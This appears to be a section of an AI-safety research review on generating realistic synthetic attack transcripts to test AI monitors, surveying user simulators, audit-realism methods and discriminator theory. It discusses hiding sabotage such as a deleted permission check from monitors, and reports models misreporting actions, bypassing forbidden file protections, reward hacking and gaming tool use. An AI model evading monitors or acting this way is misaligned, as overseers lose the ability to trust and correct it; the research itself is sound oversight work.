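*Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) describes UserLM-2.0, a simulator trained with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, against a discriminator that was updated during training. The simulator receives a goal, such as planning a cybersecurity workshop, and pursues it over several messages to an assistant. Gul and colleagues wanted to avoid the faults of prompted chat models, which tend to state the whole goal in one polished message, and of models fine-tuned on real user data, which sound natural but wander off the task.

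To build the simulator, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on users' messages from 199,249 filtered WildChat conversations, then trained it for 156 steps with GRPO. The discriminator had 395 million parameters, about a twentieth of the simulator's size, and they trained it again every 25 steps. Half of its training data came from the latest 25 steps and half from everything before.

The reward for a conversation was

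quality × (coverage + naturalness + termination).

Quality is 1 if the simulated user doesn't copy the goal word for word, repeat itself or slip into the assistant's role, and 0 otherwise. A quality score of 0 cancels the other scores. Coverage is the share of the goal's parts that the user conveys, as judged by a language model. Naturalness is 1 if the discriminator gives the conversation more than a 50% chance of being real, and 0 otherwise. Termination adds 0.2 for ending the conversation once the goal is complete and subtracts 0.2 for ending it too soon.

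A simulator could get full coverage by paraphrasing its instructions, so Gul and colleagues gave it only a vague version of the goal and gave the judge a detailed list. The simulator then had to generate plausible details itself.

The reward adds coverage and naturalness, so a conversation can score well on one alone. Out of a possible 2.2, a natural conversation that conveys half the goal and never ends scores 1.5, while an unnatural one that conveys the whole goal and ends properly scores 1.2. That may be acceptable for a simulated user, but a synthetic attack needs the multiplied reward described earlier.

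### What the adversarial reward added

Gul and colleagues counted a conversation as valid if it passed the quality check, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the goal and fooled at least one of three discriminators. UserLM-2.0 produced valid conversations for 46.2% of goals, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator and 80.2% for real users. Prompted frontier models did much worse; GPT-5.6-Sol reached 6.7%.

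Much of this gain has little to do with the adversarial part. Before reinforcement learning, Gul and colleagues' own fine-tuned model already produced valid conversations 27.8% of the time. Reinforcement learning raised its naturalness pass rate, the share of conversations that fooled at least one of three discriminators, only from 68.2% to 71.8%. Coverage rose more, from 76.0% to 88.0%, and the share of conversations that ended properly rose from 62.5% to 82.8%. The naturalness standard is also lenient, and on the strictest discriminator UserLM-2.0 did worse than the model it started from.

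The discriminator's main contribution was to prevent damage. Gul and colleagues trained otherwise similar simulators with other naturalness rewards, or with none:

| Naturalness reward | Naturalness pass rate | Valid conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator retrained every 25 steps | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| None | 42.0% | 20.7% |
| Language model comparing with a real conversation | 24.5% | 7.0% |
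| Language model rating from 1 to 5 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| Discriminator trained once, then frozen | 11.3% | 7.8% |

Training for the task alone reduced the pass rate from 68.2% to 42.0%, since it did not reward the simulator for sounding like a person. Using a frozen discriminator gave much worse results. In early runs, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing far longer messages over fewer turns. Its conversations settled into a narrow range of lengths that reliably fooled the frozen discriminator but that other discriminators easily recognised.

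The language-model judges failed in a similar way, although they ran on a model with 9 billion parameters, more than twenty times as many as the discriminator. They had only instructions and a few examples to work from. When Gul and colleagues tuned the prompt for the comparison judge, the best version identified the real conversation 71% of the time, well above chance. Yet training against it left the simulator less natural than training with no naturalness reward. A judge can be good enough to measure realism roughly and still be a poor target for training, because training pushes the simulator toward the cases the judge gets wrong.

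Removing the rewards for coverage and termination raised the pass rate to 81.2%, but only 19.0% of conversations were valid, mostly because the simulator rarely ended them properly.

UserLM-2.0 also performed worse as goals gained more parts. With one-part goals, 91% of its conversations were valid. With seven-part goals, only 12.6% were, compared with 82% for real users. The simulator was therefore least reliable on long, demanding conversations, which of these conversations are the most like an agent's work.

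### Remembering old fakes

A discriminator that trains only on the latest outputs can forget flaws it once recognised, and the generator can then produce them again. Damani and colleagues describe this forgetting and the resulting cycling as common failures of adversarial training. They train their discriminator on a mixture of recent and older outputs, and Gul and colleagues use an equal mix of the two. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies a similar idea to imitating another model's answers. The discriminator keeps training on earlier answers as negative examples, while only fresh answers update the generator.

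Zhu and colleagues did the reverse and trained each discriminator only on the newest simulator's sessions, so that its feedback would address current flaws and not ones the simulator had already fixed. The drawback is that an old flaw that returns during the next update would go unpenalised until a new discriminator had learned to recognise it again. Such forgetting could explain the uneven recovery in vocabulary, though three rounds are too few to tell.

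For synthetic attacks, forgetting would also matter because the monitor may have seen fakes from earlier rounds. If old flaws return, the monitor could use what it learned from those fakes. Overseers would want the discriminator to remember at least as far back as the monitor does.

### Training against a fixed judge

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, had better results with a judge that never changes. Their simulator, built on an 8-billion-parameter model, writes one reply at a time in the style of a particular person. A judge with 397 billion parameters sees some of that person's earlier messages, the real reply and the simulated one, and gives a score s from 1 (the real reply is clearly the human one) to 7 (the simulated reply is). The reward is

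(min(s, 5) − 1)/6.

A score of 4 means the judge can't choose, and earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7 all earn 0.67, so replies that seem much more human than the real one earn no extra reward. Wang and colleagues added this cap after early runs produced such replies. They also penalised replies much longer or shorter than the real one, which prevents the trick that defeated the frozen discriminator in UserLM-2.0's early runs.

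They then asked 360 people to pick the real reply, and collected 600 judgments for each simulator in each setting. In chats with an AI assistant, people picked the simulated reply 57% of the time, up from 49% before reinforcement learning. On Reddit threads, they picked it 50% of the time, up from 41%. A simulator trained to match the content of the real reply did about as well on Reddit, at 52%, so the advantage of the realism reward is clear only for chats. The 57% for chats is above chance, so people could tell the replies apart to some extent but tended to mistake the simulated one for the real one.

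These results seem to conflict with those of Gul and colleagues, who present their experiments as evidence against rewards from language-model judges. Several differences could explain the conflict. Wang and colleagues' judge was over forty times larger, could compare replies with the person's earlier messages, and scored single replies rather than whole conversations. The evaluations also differed, since Gul and colleagues tested their simulators with trained discriminators, whereas Wang and colleagues relied on people and another language model. A fresh discriminator might have found patterns in the replies that the people and the model missed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a simulator may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots, and they treat the human results as only a partial answer to this problem.

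### Realism without a discriminator

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated user largely by spelling out what real users do. It fine-tuned a model on real conversations, some with the users' own accounts of why they sent each message, and then used reinforcement learning to teach it 13 habits, such as leaving a requirement unstated, changing the goal halfway or refusing to answer a clarifying question. A judge scored whether each habit appeared naturally and at a sensible point, and penalised the simulator for describing the habit instead of showing it.

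The 9-billion-parameter version scored 94.0 on a measure of how closely simulated users behave like real ones, compared with 80.6 for Claude Opus 5. Most of the improvement came from how the simulated users released information and paced the conversation. Phan and colleagues report no test against a fresh discriminator, so it is unclear how easily a trained observer could recognise the simulator.

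They do give a clear example of the harm that unrealistic simulated users can cause. One agent, built on GPT-5.5, completed 63.6% of its tasks with real users. When frontier models played the users, it completed 82.4% to 84.4%, because the models were more explicit and cooperative than people are. With purpose-built simulators, its completion rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. An overseer's catch rate can be inflated in the same way when synthetic attacks are easier to catch than real ones.

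Much of this approach could carry over to attacks, since overseers could write down how a careful saboteur might behave. For example, the saboteur might be explicit where the user asked a question and silent about everything else. But Phan and colleagues derived their 13 habits from records of real users, whereas overseers would have to guess at an AI saboteur's habits, and the generator would reproduce their guesses.

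### From users to attacks

Every simulator that worked began with a model already trained on real users' writing. Zhu and colleagues had 160,000 sessions for fine-tuning, and Gul and colleagues had most of their 199,249 conversations. Adversarial training then removed flaws or kept new ones from appearing. No comparable collection of real attacks exists, so the initial output of a synthetic attack generator would be much less realistic.

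The discriminators that Zhu and colleagues used to measure realism needed far less data. They trained on 1,600 sessions, about 800 of them real. Overseers can't yet collect 800 real attacks, but they could easily find 800 harmless sessions. The loop could therefore train on the harmless activity around an attack well before it could train on attacks themselves.

Adversarial loops outside user simulation also depend on plentiful examples. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* used GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts, and the researchers could have requested more. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) trains a model to reason by pitting it against a critic that learns to tell its answers from experts'. The motivation is that expert answers are abundant in many fields where automatic checks are scarce. Overseers have the opposite problem, because they can check automatically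 whether the invoice edit works but have hardly any examples to imitate.

The user's messages are also only a small part of what a monitor reads. Gul and colleagues at first let their discriminator see the assistant's replies as well, and it separated real from simulated conversations perfectly, because the simulated ones used a different assistant with a different style. They solved this by hiding the assistant's replies. Overseers can't hide the agent's side from the monitor, because it contains the attack. They would have to use the same agent in real and synthetic sessions, and also make the tool output and files realistic. UserLM-2.0 didn't require any of this, because its conversations involve no tools or files. Gul and colleagues point to a shortage of varied data on people working with agents, though they see recently collected coding sessions as a promising start.

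The developer's side of the session is the part of the loop most likely to carry over directly. Real requests to coding agents are plentiful, and a discriminator could learn from them to detect whether a simulated developer interrupts, changes course and makes typos as real developers do. In the invoice example, the discriminator would cover the request to fix the due dates and any later messages from the developer, but not the edit.

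Overseers would then have trouble telling whether the loop had improved their test. Zhu and colleagues could compare the problems that simulated users exposed with those that real users met, and Phan and colleagues could compare an agent's success with simulated users to its success with real ones. For a similar check, overseers would need the monitor's catch rate on real attacks, which is what they are using synthetic attacks to estimate.

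## Can realism be raised without training a generator?

Overseers can make synthetic transcripts more realistic without changing any model's weights. They can use more computation on each transcript, having the generator draft, criticise and rewrite it before any of it reaches the model under test. They can also build on real prompts, real code or whole real sessions, so that the generator invents less. Neither approach needs the hundreds of thousands of examples used to train the simulated users in the last section. Researchers have tried both mainly on audits, where the auditor acts as the generator.

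### Filtering and rewriting

The simplest form of the first approach is the realism filter that Anthropic added in Petri 2.0. A separate model reads each of the auditor's messages and tool results before the target does, and requests a rewrite of anything too implausible. The filter has to remove environment tells while leaving whatever makes the scenario a test. In the invoice attack, it should reject a test suite that takes exactly 2.00 seconds on every run, but accept the deleted permission check. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary between the two is often unclear and that the filter sometimes blocks too much or too little.

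On Claude models, the filter alone reduced stated evaluation awareness by a median of 37.2%. Rewriting the seeds by hand reduced it by 21.7%, and doing both reduced it by 47.3%.

A filter stops once a message is good enough. Critique refinement, which Ahlqvist and colleagues developed, keeps improving messages that might already have passed. It handles each of the auditor's actions as follows:

1. The auditor drafts a candidate, such as the result of a tool call.
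2. A copy of the target model reads the conversation so far, with the candidate at the end, and writes a critique explaining what would make it look more like real use.
3. The auditor revises the candidate.
4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions in context and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner goes back to step 2 for another round.
5. Several such chains run in parallel, and their winners meet in a knockout bracket.
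6. The target receives the overall winner. The auditor's own history keeps only that version, without the drafts and critiques.

The main experiments used four chains of two rounds each, so every action took 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons. An audit could last up to 30 turns.

The procedure resembles the adversarial loop, with the auditor as generator and the target as discriminator. Unlike a single score, a critique can identify the faulty line. However, the auditor's weights stay the same, so the next audit starts with the same flaws, and fixing them takes just as much work.

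Ahlqvist and colleagues ran 149 seeds on four target models, with each target also judging the realism of its own audits:

| Target and judge | Win rate, ordinary Petri | Win rate with critique refinement |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The gains are large in relative terms, but the two models that were hardest to fool still identified the audit more than 90% of the time. The scores may also overstate the gains, because the target model both chose between drafts and judged the finished audits. A separately trained discriminator might detect flaws that the target missed in both roles. A human rater, working mostly blind, provided some independent support by finding less stated awareness in the refined audits for all four targets. However, the rater saw only transcripts that an automated judge had already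 flagged.

### More rounds or more attempts?

Ahlqvist and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of chains separately on Sonnet 4.6. Sixteen rounds in a single chain raised the win rate from 9% to 34%. Choosing the best of up to eight drafts without critique barely raised it. Their explanation is that each critique identifies a flaw that the next draft can remove, while extra drafts only sample more of the auditor's usual habits. For example, if every draft of a test log has suspiciously round timings, choosing the best draft won't remove them.

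How drafts were chosen mattered less. With four rounds, pairwise comparison raised the win rate from 12% to 30%. Scoring each draft by the probability the model assigned to real use gave 29%, and asking the model to write down a probability gave 37%.

The extra computation could instead go toward longer audits. To compare the two uses with roughly similar amounts of computation, Ahlqvist and colleagues raised the limit from 30 turns to 235 and let the auditor roll back and try again. Audits then had a median of five to nine branches, depending on the target. On Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic branch had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same reference transcripts. On Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the best branch was hardly more realistic than an ordinary audit.

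Using the same comparisons to pick the best branch and to score it also exaggerated the gain. On Sonnet 4.6, this gave an apparent win rate of 26%, about 8 points of which came from luck.

The longer audits did find more misbehaviour. When Ahlqvist and colleagues selected the most concerning branch instead of the most realistic one, it scored higher for concerning behaviour than the refined audits on all three targets. Some of the difference came from branches that had drifted from the seed. Among branches that stayed close to it, the difference on Sonnet 4.6 nearly vanished (0.36 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1). Making more attempts may work better for overseers who only want to find out whether a model can be provoked, while those who need a catch rate that holds in real use have more reason to put effort into realism.

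### Keeping the attack in the transcript

As the power station audit showed, refined audits tend to drift from their purpose, especially with GPT-5.5. This may have been because GPT-5.5 often supplied a complete rewrite for the auditor to paste in. But when Ahlqvist and colleagues prevented this on the ten seeds most prone to drift, the audits did not follow the seeds any more closely, so the problem seems to lie in the advice itself.

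The audits also began to measure something different, as they became less direct, built up more slowly and ran longer. The share of audits that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 9% to 38% for Sonnet 4.6, from 6% to 46% for Opus 4.8 and from 18% to 72% for GPT-5.5.

The scenarios changed in similar ways for every target, but the targets reacted differently. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests presented as routine work. In one audit, a law partner dismissed its objection, and it then drafted legal claims that it had just called unsound in its own memo. Opus 4.8 more often misreported its work, for example by telling a director that a notice had gone to two named people, although it had no email tool. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. Its transcripts with a high score for such behaviour fell from 13 to 5, largely because the refined scenarios no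 longer contained the pressure that had provoked it.

This is a bigger problem for a synthetic attack, where the harm has to appear in the transcript. A critic asked to make the invoice session look more like real use might well start by changing the edit that deletes the permission check. Overseers could lock that edit and let the critic change only the rest, or they could run the attack check on every draft and discard those that fail before any comparison.

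Even a draft that passes the check may no longer contain the same attack. Suppose a critic suggests adding a line to the agent's closing message: "I also removed the download check, which looked redundant." Customers can still download one another's invoices, so the attack works, and the message may be more believable because coding agents usually report their changes. But the agent has now disclosed the edit, so the transcript shows a bad decision rather than hidden sabotage. A monitor's catch rate on such transcripts would be weak evidence of how well it catches concealed attacks.

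The overseers would therefore need a second check for concealment, and perhaps others for severity and type of attack, because refinement can degrade any property that nothing checks. They would also need to decide who writes the critiques. If the model under test wrote them, the overseers would be taking advice from the untrusted monitor.

### Real prompts, tools and software

Real material can remove many environment tells without any search. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index for finding suitable ones. They tried it on five scenarios in which a coding agent had to fix a bug. Each scenario included one test that was impossible to pass. The user had told the agent not to change the tests, so changing them counted as reward hacking.

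With Sonnet 4.5 as judge, the library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. This is partly explained by the judge's reasoning, which cited overly clean audits much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. But it cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often. Kissane and colleagues suggest that the more complicated environment was harder for the auditor to track. A real codebase has hundreds of details that later tool results must agree with, and the auditor still has to invent those results.

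The library worked almost as well when its codebases were only loosely related to the task, although the auditor then tended to ignore them and invent its own. For conversations, Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor real user messages as inspiration for five sycophancy scenarios, but its own opening messages became at most slightly more realistic.

Ahlqvist and colleagues went further by running the target inside its real harness, the software that surrounds a model and supplies its system prompt, tools and automatic reminders. Their method, DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness, where SWE stands for software engineering), intercepts the traffic between the harness and the model. The harness assembles the model's context as it would in real use, while the auditor still plays the user and invents the tool results.

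On coding audits, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI. The other three targets gained only one or two percentage points, which could be chance. Adding four rounds of critique brought GPT-5.5 to 9%. Stated awareness barely changed with DISH alone but fell sharply with the added critique.

The harness is probably the easiest part of a synthetic attack to make realistic, because overseers already have the one their agents use. If the invoice transcript came from the company's real harness, it would contain the usual system prompt and tool definitions. The monitor could still detect an invented test log, since a real harness doesn't make the tool results real.

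### Replaying real sessions

Overseers can also keep most of a real session and generate only the end. Ahlqvist and colleagues describe a method called LURE, which replays a real agent session and then adds a test request. They say it comes close to the realism of genuine conversations. Lim and Neo (2026) say in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that LURE can't reveal behaviour that takes several turns to develop, because it adds only one request.

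Lim and Neo instead handed real sessions to an auditor partway through. They took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of people's work with coding agents. For each one, a language model chose a natural place to cut, and an auditor then played the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. The auditor steered the session toward one of three situations, such as one where the agent had to edit a file that turned out to be write-protected.

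A judge compared 90 of these audits with 30 real sessions. Ten of the real sessions contained misbehaviour by the agent, so that misbehaviour alone would not reveal the audit. The audits had a win rate of 42%, compared with 43% for the unmodified sessions they started from and 29% for audits invented from scratch. The difference between 42% and 43% was well within sampling error, though there were only ten source sessions.

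Comparing the audits with their own source sessions is a good way to avoid treating 50% as the target. But the judge read whole transcripts, much of which were real. Differences between source sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the audits' scores, so the scores may mainly reflect the real part. A harder test would show the judge one real opening with two endings, one real and one simulated. The judge and the auditor were also the same inexpensive model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the judge may rate the auditor's unrealistic output as normal.

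The targets rarely voiced suspicion. In 5 of 900 audits they seemed unsure whether the situation was real, compared with 1 of 100 untouched sessions. In one of the five, Kimi K3 said that an identifier the auditor had invented looked fake, which is another sign that tool results are a weak point.

These audits can also supply unscripted misbehaviour, which overseers lack. In the test with the write-protected file, the agents bypassed the protection in 87% to 94% of sessions. Many may have mistaken the protection for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a project rule that forbade changing such files. Two of the three models stopped, but Kimi K3 still bypassed the protection in 13 of 100 sessions. Sessions like these could provide reference transcripts, though the agents were trying to finish the user's task, not sabotage it.

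### Simulating a whole deployment

OpenAI uses replay on a much larger scale. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four earlier models. They cut each one after a randomly chosen user message and had the model being tested write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often that model would misbehave after release.

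OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when classifying single conversations, labeled 5.4% of real ones and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It gave that label to almost every transcript from traditional evaluations. The close match between real and simulated conversations is less surprising because GPT-5.2 had written the replies in both, so only the sampling software and the tools could differ.

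Coding agents are a harder test, since one session may involve hundreds of tool calls. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be dangerous, so Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools. They used about 120,000 sessions from OpenAI's own staff and gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real result when the new model made the same call
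- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

A discriminator, also based on GPT-5.4, was given the beginning of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, which is almost exactly chance. Ahlqvist and colleagues' re-created sessions did much worse in the same strict kind of comparison, but their auditor had far less real material to draw on.

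Williams and colleagues also ran something close to an adversarial loop, but on prompts instead of weights. Over eight rounds, AI agents alternately improved the simulator's prompt and the discriminator's. The 49.5% therefore calls for the same caution as the score of any discriminator used in training, because the agents had tuned the simulator's prompt against earlier versions of the same discriminator. A fresh discriminator trained on some of the 120,000 sessions would give stronger evidence.

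The forecasts are another check on realism, since a good simulation should reproduce real behaviour as well as look right. Most forecasts were fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments.

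The absolute error is only 0.03 percentage points, which a total variation distance as small as 0.0003 would allow. A simulation can therefore be almost impossible to tell from real use and still get the rate of a rare behaviour wrong by a factor of twenty. This matters less for a catch rate, which is a share of attacks rather than of all sessions.

Replay could also produce unscripted attacks. If a model sabotages one session in 10,000, replaying a million sessions should yield about 100 cases, provided the model behaves as it would in real use. Someone would still have to find them, and a monitor that misses sabotage in real sessions would probably miss it in replayed ones too. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting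 for the bias.

Outsiders also can't use the best sessions, because they are private. Replaying public WildChat conversations predicted the real rates of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models to within about a factor of three on average. But Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents than for the others. Public chats are therefore a poor substitute for the records in which someone would plant an invoice attack.

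### Does realism change what the test measures?

If models behave well because they recognise a test, more realistic tests should reveal more misbehaviour. The results so far don't show a consistent pattern.

In Kissane and colleagues' bug-fixing scenarios, the library of real material made no significant difference to how often Sonnet 4.5 changed the tests. With 50 audits in each condition, though, a difference of less than about 20 percentage points could go undetected if the rate was near one half. The older Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that it is or isn't being tested.

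Anthropic found broadly similar rates of misbehaviour with and without the changes in Petri 2.0, except that several models took less unrequested action with the changes. After reading the transcripts, its researchers thought this was probably because some models missed the opportunities for misbehaviour, which the researchers had made less obvious by placing them later and surrounding them with ordinary material. In several of Lim and Neo's audits, the agent also had no chance to misuse a colleague's password or access token, because it never ran the command that would have revealed it.

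Gram, a framework similar to Petri for auditing Gemini agents, produced the most striking fall. Ahlqvist and colleagues report that measured sabotage dropped to nearly zero with more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave. Fewer nudges could account for much of that drop even if realism had no effect. The agents may also have been playing along with scenarios they recognised as artificial, in which case the earlier tests overstated the danger.

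DISH gives somewhat cleaner evidence because it changes the surroundings but keeps the same seeds. Concerning behaviour rose slightly for most targets, with the largest increase in Gemini 3.5 Flash (from 0.31 to 0.41), and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Stated awareness hardly changed, so it is hard to tell whether less suspicion caused any of these changes.

A monitor's catch rate would be ambiguous in the same way. If it fell from 90% to 60% after the overseers improved their attacks, the monitor might have lost the clues that showed the attacks were fake, or the attacks themselves might have become harder to see. Overseers could distinguish these explanations by planting the same edit in invented and real sessions. If the monitor caught it more often in the invented sessions, the difference couldn't come from the edit. The monitor might have been relying on signs that the environment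 was fake, but real sessions may also be longer and messier, which would hide the edit better. Matching the sessions for length and complexity would help rule out this second explanation.

### What an edited record leaves to check

Suppose the overseers take a real session about late due dates and add the deletion of the permission check near the end. Everything before the deletion is a genuine record, so its typos, timings and file lengths can't help a discriminator. The discriminator can only use the deletion, judged against what came before it, and whatever follows.

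This can make a large difference, because small clues accumulate over a transcript. Suppose the total variation distance (TV) between each invented message and a real one, given the same preceding conversation, is at most 0.02. By the formula given earlier for batches of transcripts, the limit for the whole transcript is 0.70 with 60 invented messages and 0.06 with three. If a monitor catches 90% of the synthetic attacks, it is guaranteed to catch at least 20% of real ones under the first limit and at least 84% under the second. The discriminator's task is also easier to define, because overseers can train it on pairs of transcripts that are identical up to the edit, so it can't score well by learning which topics or users are common in tests.

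The figure of 0.02 is optimistic for the edit itself, since overseers have few real attacks with which to compare it.

A genuine session may also be one in which a real attack would be unlikely. Real saboteurs would choose when to attack, perhaps when nobody is watching the agent's work. If half of real attacks happen in unattended overnight sessions but only 10% of the edited records come from such sessions, the TV is at least 0.40, even though every record is authentic. A 90% catch rate in the test would then guarantee no more than 50% in use. Random sampling doesn't fix this, because it makes deployment simulation representative of ordinary use, not of attacks.

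Everything after the edit has to be consistent with it, so an early edit can force the overseers to regenerate much of the transcript. Editing near the end avoids most of this, but a monitor could learn that planted edits always come late. Varying the position would be safer, and the tool simulator's aids would help with the early edits. For example, the overseers could apply the edit to a copy of the code and rerun the real commands.

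The style may also change noticeably where a different writer takes over. In Lim and Neo's audits, a Claude model had written the agent's part up to the cut, and a different company's model wrote the rest. They warn that a target may notice that it didn't write the earlier messages. A monitor could look for the same change of style, so the model that produced the original session should also write the edit. The monitor also must not have access to the original. If it has already reviewed that session, or saw it in public training data, it could find the edit by comparing the two versions.

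Overseers can test for traces of editing without any real attacks. They could have the same model make harmless edits to real sessions, following the procedure it would use to insert attacks, then train a fresh discriminator to tell edited sessions from untouched ones. If the discriminator finds the harmless edits, the procedure leaves traces that would also expose an attack. In a similar test, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own coding sessions and found rates of misbehaviour close to those in the real sessions.

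## What can a weaker discriminator prove about a stronger observer?

A discriminator that does no better than chance at telling real transcripts from synthetic ones proves very little about an observer that knows more. That observer may still be able to tell them apart almost every time.

### A checksum with a secret key

Suppose the software that records an agent's sessions ends each record with a checksum, a number from 0 to 255 computed from the rest of the record and a secret 128-bit key. The checksums look random to anyone without the key. The generator doesn't have the key and ends each fake with a random number. Its fakes are otherwise perfect.

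An observer with the key can recompute the checksum. Every real record passes, but a fake passes only one time in 256. The total variation distance (TV) is therefore 1 − 1/256, or about 0.996, and the observer classifies 99.8% of records correctly. A monitor with the key that flagged only attacks with a wrong checksum would catch 99.6% of synthetic attacks and no real attacks.

A discriminator without the key stays at 50% accuracy, even after training on a million labelled records. Those records contain more than enough information to identify the key. Each real record rules out about 255 of every 256 wrong keys, so 20 of them would almost certainly leave only the right one. But finding it would take too much computation, because there are 2¹²⁸ keys to try.

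Making the discriminator larger wouldn't help, but a tiny program with the key built in would be almost perfect. A score of 50% can therefore mean either that no discriminator of that size could detect a difference, or that one could but training didn't find it.

In coding sessions, the hidden key is more likely to be something the monitor has memorised. Many software projects contain a lock file, which lists a cryptographic hash (a long string computed from a file's contents) for each package the project uses. A generator that invents a lock file will write random characters in place of the hashes. A large model could detect this if it has memorised the real hash of a popular package, but a small model that has memorised fewer hashes could not.

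### What a limited discriminator misses

The theorem of Arora and colleagues mentioned earlier gives a way to fool a discriminator of a given size. The generator repeats transcripts chosen at random from a large sample of real ones. A discriminator's gap is the difference between its average scores on real and synthetic transcripts. If the discriminator has N parameters, a sample of about N/ε² transcripts is enough to keep its gap below ε, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

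The proof assumes that the discriminator's scores are bounded and change smoothly with its parameters. Only a limited number of discriminators of that size differ appreciably from one another, so a large enough sample looks like the full distribution to all of them. Giving the discriminator more real examples doesn't help, because it lacks the capacity to memorise them.

If the discriminator has 395 million parameters, like the one used to train UserLM-2.0, and the gap is 0.1, the list would hold about 40 billion transcripts. A shorter list might work, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

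A generator that only replayed a fixed list of 1,000 real attacks would do overseers little harm. If they tested a monitor on that list alone, the share it caught would be a good estimate of the share it would catch among other real attacks, even though the total variation (TV) distance between the list and the full distribution of real attacks is close to 1. The estimate would fail only if the monitor had seen the list before, perhaps in its training data, and treated those attacks differently. The TV limit has to allow for such a monitor, so it is far too pessimistic for one that has never seen the list.

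Overseers can't avoid the problem by allowing discriminators of any size. An observer with unlimited memory could perfectly separate two batches of real transcripts, because no transcript appears in both. Arora and colleagues prove a version of this for simple numerical data, where the Jensen–Shannon divergence between a distribution and any finite sample from it is log 2, its maximum. A test on a finite sample can estimate the gap only for a limited class of discriminators.

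*On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) analyses the trade-off in choosing a class of discriminators. A larger class can detect more differences but needs more data, as with the classifier tests described earlier. Overseers with few real attacks therefore have to use a small class, which may miss differences that the monitor can detect.

Zhang and colleagues also show what a small class can promise about a stronger test. Write the stronger test as a weighted sum of small tests, plus a constant. Then

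gap of the stronger test ≤ (sum of the absolute weights) × (largest gap of any small test).

Suppose developers both greet the agent and thank it at the end in half of real sessions, and do neither in the other half. In fake sessions, each habit appears half the time, independently of the other. A discriminator that considers one habit at a time can't distinguish real sessions from fakes. One that checks whether a session has both habits or neither is right 75% of the time, because every real session passes this test but only half of the fakes do.

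The agreement check equals 1 − A − B + 2(A and B), where A and B are each 1 if the habit is present and 0 if not. Ignoring signs and the constant 1, the weights add up to 4. If the overseers' small tests include "both are present" and none has a gap above 0.01, the agreement check's gap is at most 0.04. In this example the "both are present" test has a gap of 0.25, so the overseers would have noticed the problem.

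The promise becomes useless when the stronger test combines many features. Suppose each session can contain any of eight habits. Real sessions contain a random selection with an even number of habits, while fakes contain any random selection. Each small test checks whether every habit in some chosen set is present. The largest gap between real and fake sessions on any of these tests is 1/256, which gives an accuracy of 50.2%. An observer that checks whether the number of habits is even is right 75% of the time. Building that check from the small tests takes a total weight of 3,280, so the formula limits its gap to 12.8, which rules nothing out because no gap can be larger than 1.

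Adding features also weakens a more general guarantee. Zhang and colleagues prove that even when each discriminator is a single artificial neuron, the largest gap any of them can find is exactly zero only if the two distributions are the same. But overseers never measure exactly zero. If the largest gap is δ and each record consists of d numbers, any reasonably smooth test could detect a gap of at most roughly δ^(2/(d + 3)). For a δ of 0.01, that limit is 0.1 when records have one number and 0.89 when they have 78, like the network traffic described earlier. It is probably even looser for coding transcripts, which are much more complicated.

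### Fakes that no efficient test can detect

Pseudorandom generators, from cryptography, are an even more extreme example. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can tell from a truly random one. If it turns 100 bits into 200, it can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings. It therefore can't produce most truly random strings, and the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is extremely close to 1. But the obvious way to check whether a string came from a seed is to try all 2¹⁰⁰ seeds, which is infeasible.

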